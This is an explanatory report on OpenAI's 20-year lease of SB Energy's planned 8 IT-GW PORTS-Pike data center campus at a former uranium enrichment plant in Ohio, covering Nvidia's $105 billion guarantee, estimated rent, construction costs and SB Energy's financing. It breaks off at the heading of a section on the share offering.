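# OpenAI's 20-year lease of the PORTS-Pike data center campus in Ohio and Nvidia's guarantee behind it

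## The site, the parties and what was signed

PORTS-Pike is a planned data center campus at and around a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, in Pike County, southern Ohio. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years from SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to provide a guarantee of up to $105 billion covering a little over half of that capacity. It also agreed to supply all of the AI hardware on the site and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. SB Energy had not yet built any of the capacity. When it announced the deal, OpenAI (2026) made development conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

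OpenAI signed 17 separate leases, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026). In a draft of its terms with the developer, Pike County (2026) expects up to 17 data center buildings, which suggests one lease per building. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the contracted total at 8,024 megawatts, based on SB Energy's filing for a stock market listing. That averages about 470 megawatts per building if there are 17.

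SB Energy leases out, and Nvidia guarantees, "land, power and shell", the industry's phrase for a site, its electricity supply and its buildings, without the chips and servers inside. SB Energy delivers everything up to and including the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, and leaves the servers and chips to the customer, according to the summary of its November filing in Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026). None of Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee therefore covers chips. Chips also age much faster than buildings, and a 20-year lease would outlast several generations of them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, presented the site as one that OpenAI can upgrade "repeatedly with each new generation" of hardware, according to the joint press release from Nvidia (2026).

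### The enrichment plant

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then produced the material for American nuclear weapons, picked the site in 1952. According to the Department of Energy's history of the plant, the commission chose it for its large expanse of fairly flat ground, plentiful electric power, dependable source of water, local labor and transport routes. The plant needed a lot of electricity because it enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium in gas form through porous barriers. Each pass raises the share of the useful isotope only slightly, so the gas has to go through thousands of stages. At its peak the plant drew about 2,100 megawatts.

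The contractor, Peter Kiewit Sons, finished the plant in March 1956, six months early. It cost $750 million, against an estimate of $1.2 billion. The plant first made uranium for weapons and later fuel for commercial reactors. Enrichment ended in May 2001, and ten years later USEC, the company that had run the plant, returned it to the government for decontamination and decommissioning, according to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Background*. The cleanup began in 1989 and continues. The plant takes up about 1,200 of the 3,777 acres of federal land there, according to the department.

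The site appeals to a data center developer mostly because of the grid capacity the enrichment plant left behind. In a filing for prospective shareholders, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, SB Energy said that the campus sits on "the site of a retired large industrial load" and that the transmission lines have room partly because the plant closed. That helps explain why the first 800 megawatts can run largely on the existing grid. But the old connection falls far short of what the whole campus needs, because the computers alone would need almost four times what the plant drew at its peak, and cooling would add to that.

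### From a federal list to a lease

In 2025 the Energy Department put the plant on a list of 16 federal sites where it might invite technology companies to build data centers, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants for former Ohio uranium*. On January 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it and SoftBank were investing $1 billion in SB Energy, OpenAI's future landlord in Ohio, and that it had signed a 1.2-gigawatt lease with the company for a campus in Texas.

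Two separate federal announcements followed in Ohio. On February 17, the Trump administration announced a $33 billion, 9.2-gigawatt gas-fired power plant. It was one of three projects that Japan would finance under a trade deal that had lowered American tariffs on its goods (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump says Japan to invest in energy industrial projects in Ohio Texas*, 2026). The data center came on March 20, when the Energy and Commerce Departments announced a partnership with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio to redevelop the site (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy and Power America's AI*, 2026), so March 20 is the better date for the start of the campus as a public project.

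Officials and executives broke ground on March 20. The plan then was to start with 189 acres of the federal site, according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that no tenant had publicly committed to the campus at that point, although OpenAI was an obvious guess. News of lease talks with OpenAI came out on June 10, and the companies announced the signed deal on August 17. SB Energy filed publicly for its stock market listing on September 1, and much of what outsiders know about the arrangement comes from that filing.

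The lease runs for 20 years, according to OpenAI, Nvidia and the landlord's lawyers, in Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*. The site is in Pike County, in southern Ohio. An early Axios report, *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*, incorrectly gave the term as 10 years and put the campus in central Ohio. The campus will span federal and private land, though it is often described simply as being on federal land. SB Energy's early permit applications concerned private parcels.

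### Who does what

SB Energy is a young company for a project of this size. It started in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to AI only in 2025, when it bought a data center engineering and operations firm, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). In June 2026 it operated about 2.2 gigawatts of solar power and batteries in California and Texas, but no data centers. Its parent, SoftBank, is also OpenAI's partner in Stargate, a program to build data centers.

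| Role | Party | Part in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and landlord | SB Energy | Builds, owns and operates the data centers |
| Landlord's parent | SoftBank | Controls SB Energy |
| Tenant | OpenAI | Leases about 8 IT-GW for 20 years |
| Guarantor and chip supplier | Nvidia | Backs the initial 4.25 IT-GW, supplies all AI hardware, invests in SB Energy |
| Power builder | A SoftBank affiliate outside SB Energy | Develops the gas plants |
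| Grid company | AEP Ohio | Builds new transmission lines at SB Energy's expense |
| Federal landowner | US Department of Energy | Leases land at the former plant to an SB Energy affiliate |
| Federal partner for the gas plants | US Department of Commerce | Awarded funding under the trade deal with Japan |

Public statements differ on who will build the power plants. According to the August press release, SB Energy and SoftBank will together build at least 10 gigawatts of generation. But in its listing documents, which expose a company to lawsuits if they mislead investors, SB Energy wrote, "We do not expect to own or operate the gas-fired generation facilities" (quoted by Latitude Media). A SoftBank affiliate is developing them, and SB Energy specifies that this affiliate is not its subsidiary. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the affiliate would operate the plants for a vehicle owned jointly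 by the Commerce Department and an arm of a Japanese state bank. SB Energy, the landlord, has therefore promised capacity that depends on power plants it does not expect to control.

Nvidia is a guarantor, not the tenant, although its press release describes it as having "secured" capacity at the site. It has given a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to cover a shortfall, up to a limit, if an asset proves worth less than a set amount after its tenant fails. Nvidia owes the landlord nothing under this guarantee while OpenAI pays its rent.

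The tenant, OpenAI, and its guarantor, Nvidia, are both investors in the landlord, SB Energy. OpenAI invested $500 million earlier in 2026, according to TechRepublic, and Nvidia is also buying a stake.

### Gigawatts of power and gigawatts of computing

Reports put the size of the campus at 10, 9.2 or 8 gigawatts. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The new power plants would have a capacity of 10 gigawatts, of which 9.2 gigawatts would come from gas. The 8 gigawatts are computing capacity, measured in IT gigawatts (IT-GW). One IT-GW is one billion watts delivered to computing equipment, not counting cooling, losses and reserve. The companies write in Nvidia's press release that the 10 gigawatts of generation "results in 8 IT-GW".

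The parties themselves have mixed up generating capacity and computing load. In its fact sheet of March 20, the Department of Energy (2026) promised "10 GW of new compute power" and counted the 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation as part of it. Kirkland & Ellis describe a "10 GW data center" and, in the next sentence, a customer for 8 IT-GW. *Digital infrastructure*, a page on the website of the developer, SB Energy, lists PORTS-Pike at 10 gigawatts and a campus in Milam County, Texas, at about 750 megawatts, but only the Texas figure is computing load. Measured by computing load, the Ohio campus is a little under 11 times as large as the Texas one, whereas the website's figures imply more than 13 times.

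The Energy Department announced a 10-gigawatt data center in March, and OpenAI leased 8 gigawatts in August. The two figures are probably different measures of the same project, rather than a sign that it shrank or that 2 gigawatts remain unleased, because the planned generation stayed at 10 gigawatts throughout.

The ratio of 10 to 8 means the plan provides an extra quarter of a watt for each watt that reaches a server. That quarter has to cover cooling fans and pumps, losses in transformers and other electrical equipment, and some reserve for when a power plant breaks down or closes for maintenance. The parties have not published a breakdown, so the following figures are hypothetical. If cooling and losses added 20% to the computing load, the campus would draw 9.6 gigawatts with every server at full power, leaving 0.4 gigawatts, or 4% of the generating capacity, in reserve. If they added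 25%, the campus would draw all 10 gigawatts and have no reserve.

The Ohio ratio looks tight compared with that of SB Energy's own project in Austin, Texas. That data center has 70 megawatts of utility capacity for 50 megawatts of computing, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that described its financing. At the same ratio of 1.4, the Ohio campus would need about 11.2 gigawatts. The comparison is rough, because utility capacity is not quite the same as generating capacity and a very large campus may well run more efficiently than a small one. But the new plants will feed the regional grid instead of being wired only to the campus, so the planners are probably counting on the grid for part of the margin. If so, it is hard to see how much "excess" generation SB Energy could offer other customers, as it has promised, once all the servers are running.

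Nvidia's guarantee covers the initial 4.25 of the 8 IT-GW, about 53%. Nvidia also holds an option on the remaining 3.75 IT-GW, which Kirkland & Ellis describes as an option to expand the credit support. The press release calls it an option "to take" the rest, which sounds as though Nvidia might use the capacity itself, but OpenAI is the customer for that capacity as well.

OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the end of construction in 2032. It does not say whether the 800 megawatts are computing load or total power, but either way they are about a tenth of the campus. This tenth is the easy part because it can use existing power lines. If nothing else opens in 2028, SB Energy has to complete roughly 1.8 gigawatts in each of the following four years.

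### How large is it?

People connected with the project have described its size in stronger terms than outside reporters have. The Department of Energy called it the world's largest AI data center. In August, Abhijeet Sathe, one of SB Energy's two chief executives, called it the world's largest construction project, with a total cost above that of the International Space Station, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026). Forster (2026), reporting for the local public broadcaster in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, wrote more cautiously that the campus "could be one of the largest in the nation".

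SB Energy's wording to investors is closer to Forster's than to Sathe's. The company believes it has "one of the largest data center portfolio capacities among data center companies", as reproduced in Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*. That claim covers all of its campuses, and PORTS-Pike makes up 8.0 of the 8.8 IT-GW.

PORTS-Pike would be about nine times as large as an ordinary large AI campus that Vantage, a data center company, is building near Milwaukee. The Vantage campus will have four data centers and 902 megawatts of computing load and is due in 2028, according to Vantage Data Centers' *Port Washington (Lighthouse)*. Two of PORTS-Pike's 17 buildings, at the average size, would have slightly more computing load than the whole Wisconsin campus. After 2028, SB Energy needs to build the equivalent of two such campuses a year.

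It is harder to tell whether PORTS-Pike is the largest of the multi-gigawatt plans, partly because the officials who say it is name neither the rival projects nor the unit they are using. Developers can quote generation, grid connection or computing load, and at PORTS-Pike the figure differs by 2 gigawatts depending on which is used. A plan may also be anything from a press release to a signed contract. At Paducah, Kentucky, another former enrichment site, NextEra Energy and Brookfield announced a data center development with the Energy Department in July, but Axios describes the plans as early stage. Fermi America, a Texas developer, had no customers when it filed to go public in September 2025, according to Latitude Media. PORTS-Pike is well ahead of both in its contracts, since it has a tenant for all 8 IT-GW. Its lead in construction is smaller. Satellite images from late October and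 early November 2026, which Cape Fear Advisors examined, show cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations.

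## What OpenAI's 20-year lease commits it to

OpenAI has agreed to rent buildings with power and cooling for 20 years and to pay for them only as SB Energy finishes them. SB Energy's figures suggest that the rent would average about $19.5 billion a year for the full 8 IT-GW. OpenAI owes no rent yet because SB Energy has not finished any buildings.

### What the rent pays for

SB Energy's responsibility ends with the rack, so OpenAI has to obtain the servers and chips separately, and the AI hardware has to be Nvidia's. OpenAI presumably also has to obtain the networking equipment that connects the servers, although Quartr lists only servers and semiconductors as the customer's responsibility.

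OpenAI may not own all of that hardware. On August 26, 2026, Nvidia filed a template of its guarantee with its quarterly report. Under one clause, OpenAI's tenant company has to pay the replacement cost of any Nvidia-owned equipment in the buildings that is lost or damaged, unless Nvidia caused the loss or damage. The lawyers evidently thought that some of Nvidia's property might be there, though this doesn't prove that Nvidia plans to rent chips to OpenAI.

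SB Energy also sells data center customers service level agreements alongside its leases, according to Renaissance Capital. Under such an agreement, the operator promises a standard of service, typically that power and cooling will almost never fail, and usually owes the customer a credit if it falls short. That promise matters more to OpenAI than to an office tenant because a power failure would idle all the chips in the building.

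Under the guarantee template, an affiliate of the landlord, not OpenAI, buys retail electricity for the tenant's benefit. The affiliate also commits to the grid company to ensure that the necessary transmission upgrades are completed. OpenAI probably pays for at least some of this through the lease, because the tenant defaults if it fails to pay "Project Agreement Costs" due under the lease, and the template defines the "Project Agreements" as the lease, the electricity contract and the transmission commitment. Nvidia redacted the list of those costs, so it is unclear how much of the power and transmission bill OpenAI has taken on.

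### When OpenAI starts to pay

OpenAI wrote in August that it "will begin paying only as completed capacity becomes available for lease". If SB Energy cannot get the permits or financing for a building and never finishes it, OpenAI should owe no rent on that building. If a building opens two years late, the rent should start two years late. SB Energy would have to carry its construction loans in the meantime, and OpenAI would have to find computing capacity elsewhere.

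The guarantee template is consistent with this but includes more steps than OpenAI's sentence suggests. It distinguishes between the date the parties sign a lease, the lease's "Commencement Date", and the point at which a building meets its conditions for being ready for service. A work letter attached to the lease covers the landlord's construction work and those conditions.

OpenAI might owe some money before a building is ready. The template mentions a security deposit without giving its size or due date, and tenants often pay deposits when they sign. The template also defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment" (RFS means ready for service), which is evidently due if a lease ends before the building is finished. Nvidia redacted how the payment is calculated, and the public text does not make clear who would owe it. Nvidia may well owe it instead of OpenAI, since the term appears in Nvidia's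 guarantee.

The 20 years probably run separately for each building. Nvidia's guarantee of each lease expires 20 years after that lease's commencement date, and the lease most likely ends at the same time. A building that opens in 2028 would then be on lease until about 2048, and one that opens in 2032 until about 2052. OpenAI would be committed for about 24 years in total, with full rent due only in the middle 16 years, when all the buildings are under lease.

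### Seventeen leases and a parent company's promise

OpenAI's 17 leases are with 17 separate landlord companies, according to Zitron's *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*, a hostile commentary on the AI industry's finances. Zitron assumes that each company will try to borrow money. Landlords usually set up separate companies for this purpose, because a lender can then get a claim on one building and its rent without taking on the risks of the other 16.

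The leases may all have the same tenant company. In the guarantee template, Nvidia left the landlord's name blank but redacted the tenant's, which suggests that only the landlord changes from lease to lease. SB Energy, in wording that Renaissance Capital reproduces, describes OpenAI as a customer "through" its affiliates, so the tenant is not OpenAI's main company.

The tenant's parent has joined each lease and guaranteed "all of Tenant's obligations" under it, so the landlord can seek payment from the parent if the tenant has no money of its own. The lease template contains no cap on this guarantee, whereas Nvidia's is capped at $105 billion. If the tenant defaulted and Nvidia paid the landlord, OpenAI would still be liable, because Nvidia could then try to recover its money from the tenant and the parent.

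The value of the parent's promise depends on which company made it, and Nvidia redacted that name too. It could be the company at the top of the OpenAI group or a holding company below it. The top company seems more likely, because Nvidia's guarantee ends early if the tenant or its parent reaches a certain credit rating, and the parties are unlikely to have included that term for a parent with no substantial business. The landlord's side seems to have a similar arrangement, since the template refers to a "Landlord Guarantor", a term it leaves the lease to define.

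The security deposit is more restricted than an ordinary one. SB Energy, the landlord, can draw on it only after an insolvency default or an uncured failure to pay, and only if it has the right to end the lease and intends to do so. It can use the deposit only for Project Agreement Costs. SB Energy therefore cannot draw on it each time OpenAI pays late.

All of these terms come from a template for the leases that Nvidia guarantees, which cover the initial 4.25 IT-GW. The leases for the other 3.75 IT-GW may have different terms.

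### How much rent

The prospectus for SB Energy's share offering lists a contracted backlog of $439 billion, which is the future revenue from signed contracts if both sides perform them. That averages about $50 billion for each of the 8.8 IT-GW SB Energy has under contract, or $2.5 billion per IT-GW a year over 20 years. At that rate, 8 IT-GW would come to about $20 billion a year.

This is slightly too high, because some of the backlog is unrelated to OpenAI. About $9 billion comes from outside the data center business, based on Latitude Media's breakdown. Another $2.5 billion is rent from a SoftBank affiliate that has leased the Cosmos campus in Austin, Texas, for 15 years, according to the prospectus as quoted by Haaland (2026) in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center*. SB Energy also plans a 900-megawatt data center in Scurry County, Texas. The Chinese financial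 journalist 李 reported in *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证* that it had no tenant, so it should not add any rent to the backlog.

OpenAI's two campuses, PORTS-Pike and Milam County, account for the remaining $427.5 billion or so. If they cost the same per gigawatt and both leases run for 20 years, the rent is $2.4 billion per gigawatt a year.

| Campus | Tenant | Computing load | Rent over the term | Average per year |
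|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, Texas | SoftBank affiliate | 50 MW | $2.5 billion | $0.17 billion |
| Milam County, Texas | OpenAI | 753 MW | about $37 billion (estimate) | about $1.8 billion |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | OpenAI | 8,024 MW | about $391 billion (estimate) | about $19.5 billion |

The assumption about Milam County makes little difference to the Ohio estimate, because that campus is so much smaller. SoftBank's rent at Cosmos comes to $3.3 billion per gigawatt a year, over a third more than the average for OpenAI's two sites. If OpenAI paid that rate at Milam County for 20 years, the estimate would fall only to $18.9 billion a year.

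The timing of the backlog suggests that the rent will start below its average. According to Zitron's report on the prospectus, SB Energy expects $1 billion of the backlog in the first two years, $12 billion in the next two, $30 billion in years five and six, $39 billion in years seven and eight, and $357 billion after that. Zitron words these as running totals, but they add up to exactly $439 billion, the whole backlog, so they must be amounts for successive periods. SB Energy therefore expects about $19.5 billion a year from all its contracts in years seven and eight. Subtracting Milam County, Cosmos and the power business leaves roughly $17 billion a year for Ohio.

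That is $2.5 billion less than the estimated average, even though the campus should be complete or nearly complete by then. The last buildings may open too late for OpenAI to owe rent on them for the whole two years. The leases may also contain annual increases, which are common in long property leases, in which case OpenAI would pay less than $19.5 billion at first and more toward the end.

Electricity could change the estimate more than any of these other factors. Quartr describes the backlog as mostly data center leases, which could mean rent alone or rent plus the power that the landlord's affiliate buys for OpenAI. Computers drawing 8 gigawatts around the clock use about 70 million megawatt-hours a year. At a hypothetical price of $50 per megawatt-hour, that would cost $3.5 billion a year, excluding power for cooling. If the backlog excludes electricity, OpenAI's yearly bill for the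 campus, not including chips, would be closer to $23 billion than to $19.5 billion.

SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy SB Energy shares later at a fixed price. SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount on the rent and will deduct their cost from its lease revenue, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. If it has already deducted that cost from the backlog, OpenAI's payments would be higher than the backlog shows, but the warrants were worth $5.5 billion in June, only a little over 1% of the total.

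The backlog is also a forecast by a company trying to sell shares. Quartr notes that it depends on management's assumptions and on SB Energy delivering the buildings. In a passage that Latitude Media quotes, SB Energy warned investors that there was "no assurance" its projects would be finished on time "or at all". The $391 billion is what OpenAI would pay if SB Energy built all 17 buildings and OpenAI stayed in them to the end of the lease, not a debt that OpenAI already has.

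### How either side could get out

OpenAI has some right to end its leases early. One of the events that end Nvidia's guarantee is "termination of the Lease by Tenant in accordance with the terms thereof", and that clause would be pointless if the tenant could never terminate. The conditions are in the leases, and could range from a right to leave if a building is years late to a right to leave at any time for a large fee. The first is more plausible, because a lender would be reluctant to finance a building whose only tenant could leave cheaply. Nvidia's guarantee would not protect the lender, since it ends when the tenant leaves in this way.

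Tenants in trouble often renegotiate instead, and OpenAI would have strong leverage if it had to deal only with SB Energy, because it has leased more than 99% of the company's contracted data center capacity. In its prospectus, SB Energy calls itself "substantially dependent" on OpenAI and ties its revenue, project financing and development plans to OpenAI's "continued performance", as quoted in International Business Times' *SoftBank's SB Energy Files for IPO, But OpenAI Dependence Emerges* (2026). But under the guarantee template, landlord and tenant may not amend a lease without Nvidia's written consent. If they did, Nvidia would not be liable for the new terms. OpenAI would therefore need Nvidia's agreement, and probably the lenders', to get a lower rent or a shorter term on the guaranteed buildings.

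SB Energy can end a lease if OpenAI defaults, but it must first notify Nvidia, which may fix the default on OpenAI's behalf, and give Nvidia time to choose among several remedies. Under the template, if SB Energy decides that finishing a building is not "commercially or economically feasible", it and Nvidia may agree to drop the building, which ends the guarantee for it. That clause seems to apply to an unfinished building whose tenant has already failed, so it is weak evidence that SB Energy could abandon a building OpenAI still wanted.

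SB Energy might build less than it planned, which its agreement with the local authorities would allow. Under the draft terms that Pike County published in November, SB Energy would owe annual payments only for the buildings it builds. Whether OpenAI could claim damages for the missing ones depends on the leases. The template permits SB Energy to sell a building with the lease attached, so OpenAI may end up with a different landlord at some of its buildings.

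OpenAI's announcement does not mention renewal or subletting. The Cosmos lease has a 15-year "initial term", according to the prospectus Haaland quotes, and leases with an initial term normally include options to extend. The Ohio leases may well include them too. OpenAI said it would use the capacity itself to train its models and serve its products. If it had too much capacity and the leases allowed subletting, it would need a subtenant willing to use Nvidia hardware, because the template restricts the building to that hardware for at least 20 years, whoever occupies it.

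### The last 3.75 IT-GW

OpenAI's leases cover the whole campus, including the buildings that Nvidia has not yet agreed to guarantee. At the estimated rate, those buildings account for about $9 billion of the yearly rent. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, OpenAI has to find another guarantor if Nvidia does not use its option to guarantee them. Nvidia's refusal would therefore not by itself release OpenAI from the leases, and finding a replacement would be difficult because few companies could credibly guarantee a sum anywhere near $100 billion.

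It is less clear what would happen if OpenAI looked for a guarantor and could not find one. The leases could treat that as a default, which would expose OpenAI's parent company to a claim, or they could let one or both sides cancel. Either way, SB Energy would struggle to borrow money for the buildings without a guarantee, and OpenAI pays no rent on buildings that have not been built. OpenAI is therefore formally committed to the second half of the campus, but its rent there depends on someone else agreeing to guarantee it.

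## How SB Energy plans to pay for the campus

SB Energy has to pay for each building before OpenAI owes any rent on it. Its forecasts suggest the Ohio buildings will cost about $157 billion. At the end of September 2026, the company had about $1 billion in cash it was free to spend. It plans to sell shares first and then borrow, but had not sold the shares by late November.

### What the campus will cost

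SB Energy expects to spend $176 billion over roughly six years on all its contracted projects, including $173 billion on data centers, according to Quartr. The data center spending covers PORTS-Pike and two campuses in Texas. It averages about $19.6 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, so PORTS-Pike's share would be about $157 billion, or $9.3 billion for each of 17 buildings. That share would be somewhat larger, but no more than $173 billion, if the forecast leaves out money SB Energy has already spent in Texas.

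The gas plants would cost another $33 billion and the new transmission lines $4.2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Japan is to finance the gas plants, so SB Energy does not have to raise that money. SB Energy told the federal permitting council in its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* that it expects no federal financing for the data centers.

The chips cost more than everything else combined. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports Jensen Huang of Nvidia as saying that the initial 4.25 IT-GW could bring his company as much as $200 billion in revenue. That is $47 billion per IT-GW. The article also reports that Nvidia could earn $600 billion by 2030 from selling OpenAI 16 gigawatts of computing, including the rest of the Ohio campus, which is $37.5 billion per gigawatt. At these rates, chips for 8 IT-GW would cost between $300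 billion and $376 billion. Both rates come from Nvidia's hopes for its own sales, and they probably cover only the first set of chips.

| Part of the campus | Estimated cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, with cooling and electrical equipment | about $157 billion | SB Energy and its lenders, repaid from OpenAI's rent |
| Gas plants | $33 billion | Japan, under the trade deal |
| Transmission lines | $4.2 billion | SB Energy |
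| First set of chips and servers | $300 billion to $376 billion | OpenAI, or a company that rents them to OpenAI |
| Total | about $494 billion to $570 billion | |

Any estimate of $500 billion or more for the campus must therefore include the chips, which make up more than 60% of the total. SB Energy's share is at most about a third. The total is rough because SB Energy may already have counted the transmission lines in its data center spending, and because the table leaves out 0.8 gigawatts of planned non-gas generation.

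SB Energy would have to spend its share long before most of the rent arrives. It expects to receive only about $43 billion of its $439 billion contracted backlog in the first six years, about a quarter of what it would spend. Lenders and shareholders would have to cover the difference.

### Borrowing against a building

Developers usually pay for a campus this large with project finance, which means borrowing against one building instead of the whole company. The borrower is the building's own landlord company, one of 17 in Ohio. The owners put in some of their own money, called equity, and lenders pay out a loan in stages as construction advances. Once the tenant moves in, the rent covers running costs first, then interest and repayments, and the owners keep the rest. If the rent stops, the lenders can take over the building, but they usually cannot demand money from the parent company.

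The owners' equity protects the lenders because it absorbs the first losses. If the owners put in 20% of the cost and the lenders put in the other 80%, the lenders can still get all their money back if the building later sells for 85% of what it cost. Lenders therefore want to know how much equity there is before they agree to a loan.

SB Energy seems to be following this order. In August, people familiar with the matter told Rooprai and Bautzer that the parties had not yet decided how to finance the campus. The equity might come from a share offering and directly from SoftBank. Once SB Energy knew the total, it would probably take out project finance loans and might also sell bonds.

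A rough example shows how much the interest rate affects what the owners have left after loan payments. An average Ohio building would cost about $9.3 billion and bring in about $1.15 billion a year in rent. The example assumes that the owners put in 20% and borrow the other $7.4 billion, repaying it in equal yearly payments over the 20-year lease. At 7% interest, they would pay $0.70 billion a year, leaving $0.45 billion for running costs and profit. At 10%, they would pay $0.87 billion, leaving $0.28 billion. These figures leave out interest during construction, which would make the loan larger.

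In the fall of 2026, investors were demanding close to 10%, or far more, from comparable borrowers. SoftBank had to offer 9.75% on part of a bond sale in September, according to *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. A bond from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, traded at a 15.76% yield in late October. At that rate, payments on the example building would be $1.23 billion a year, more than the rent. SB Energy should be able to borrow more cheaply than CoreWeave, because its lenders would have a claim on a building and, for about half the campus, Nvidia's guarantee. But the rent is too low to support a rate anywhere near CoreWeave's.

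### Why lenders hesitate

OpenAI does not have an investment-grade credit rating, which would mean that a rating agency considers it a fairly safe borrower. Many insurers and pension funds, the usual buyers of very long-term debt, can hold little or no debt below that grade. They might make an exception for a short loan, but repayment of the Ohio loans would depend on OpenAI paying rent until the late 2040s or early 2050s. Few lenders would claim to know what an AI company will be worth by then.

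If OpenAI failed, the lenders would own specialized buildings in rural Ohio and would have to find a new tenant, probably at a bad time, since whatever ruined OpenAI might well have reduced demand for AI computing. All 17 buildings would also come onto the market at once. Having 17 separate landlord companies does not reduce this risk, because they all depend on OpenAI.

The lenders also take a risk before OpenAI moves in, because an unfinished building earns no rent. Even when finished, it is of little use without electricity, some of which has to come from power plants that SB Energy does not control. Lenders can ask the developer's parent to promise to finish the building, but whether it can keep that promise depends on its finances.

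Nvidia's guarantee is meant to make up for OpenAI's weak credit. At SB Energy's average cost, the initial 4.25 IT-GW would cost about $83 billion to build, less than the guarantee's $105 billion limit. Nvidia's credit could therefore support loans for most of that cost, if lenders accept the conditions under which Nvidia would pay. The other buildings would cost about $74 billion and have no guarantee yet.

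SB Energy has borrowed before, but on a smaller scale. It wrote in its permitting notice that it had raised over $17 billion from more than 25 banks and other lenders, including JPMorgan, Bank of America and Mizuho. That is about a ninth of what the Ohio buildings would cost. Its debt was only $4.6 billion at the end of September, so it must have repaid, refinanced or not yet drawn most of the $17 billion.

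### SB Energy's accounts

SB Energy had revenue of $138.7 million in the first half of 2026, up from $83.3 million a year earlier, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). Nearly all of that revenue came from solar power and batteries. Revenue for the first nine months was $177.1 million, according to Quartr, which implies about $38 million for the third quarter, down from about $81 million in the same quarter of 2025.

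These amounts are tiny compared with SB Energy's forecast data center spending, which averages about $29 billion a year, or about 135 times its 2025 revenue of $213.5 million. Renaissance Capital lists 223 employees. Haaland found in the prospectus that SB Energy expected its first data center revenue in late 2026, from the 50-megawatt Cosmos campus in Texas. The rent there averages about $170 million a year, which would nearly double the company's revenue but cover only about two days of construction at the forecast rate.

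SB Energy cannot pay for much of the Ohio campus out of its own cash. At the end of September it had $997 million in unrestricted cash and another $1.16 billion that it could use only for set purposes. It also had $1.2 billion of debt due within a year, which is not alarming if the company can refinance.

SB Energy's net loss makes its business look much worse than it is. The company lost $3.21 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $215.5 million a year earlier. TechRepublic attributes the increase largely to changes in the estimated value of the company's warrants, which entitle OpenAI to SB Energy shares for almost nothing. SB Energy records the warrants as a liability. When its shares become more valuable, the liability grows, and the company has to report the increase as a loss even though it has not paid anyone.

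OpenAI's warrants were worth $3.6 billion when SB Energy issued them in January and $5.5 billion at the end of June, according to w.media. That increase would explain $1.9 billion of the loss. Share-based pay, which cost $594 million over the first nine months, probably explains some of the rest.

Quartr puts SB Energy's loss for the first nine months at $1.91 billion, less than the company had lost by June. If the two figures measure the loss in the same way, the company made a profit of about $1.3 billion in the third quarter. Its solar farms could not have earned that much, so the profit probably came from a fall in the value of the warrants. Of the nine-month loss, $1.2 billion came from revaluing warrants and $594 million from share-based pay. The remaining $117 million is a better guide to how much the business is losing.

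### What OpenAI and SoftBank have put in

OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy in January 2026. Ares, an investment firm, added $800 million in redeemable preferred equity, according to OpenAI. Preferred shareholders are paid before ordinary shareholders, and "redeemable" means that SB Energy may have to buy the shares back, so Ares' money works partly like a loan. The three investments total $1.8 billion, a little over 1% of the estimated cost of the Ohio buildings.

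OpenAI received warrants worth about seven times its investment in the same month. The warrants give it the right to buy 3.99 million new shares, according to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진*. The exercise price is one cent per share, according to SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment*. OpenAI would pay SB Energy about $40,000 for all the shares, which is practically nothing toward construction. The other shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company.

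SB Energy granted these warrants seven months before the Ohio leases to attract OpenAI to its Milam County campus in Texas, according to w.media. They are therefore a discount on the Texas rent rather than the Ohio rent. At their January value, they equal about a tenth of the estimated $37 billion that OpenAI would pay in Texas.

About 1.73 million of OpenAI's warrants vest, meaning that OpenAI can use them, when SB Energy completes its share offering. The rest vest in stages if the company's market value reaches certain levels. At the average value in June, the first batch was worth about $2.4 billion. TechRepublic expects OpenAI to own a single-digit percentage of SB Energy after the offering. Besides needing the buildings, OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to want the offering to go ahead at a high price.

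SB Energy has also agreed to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028, an amount too small to affect the campus's financing.

### The share offering

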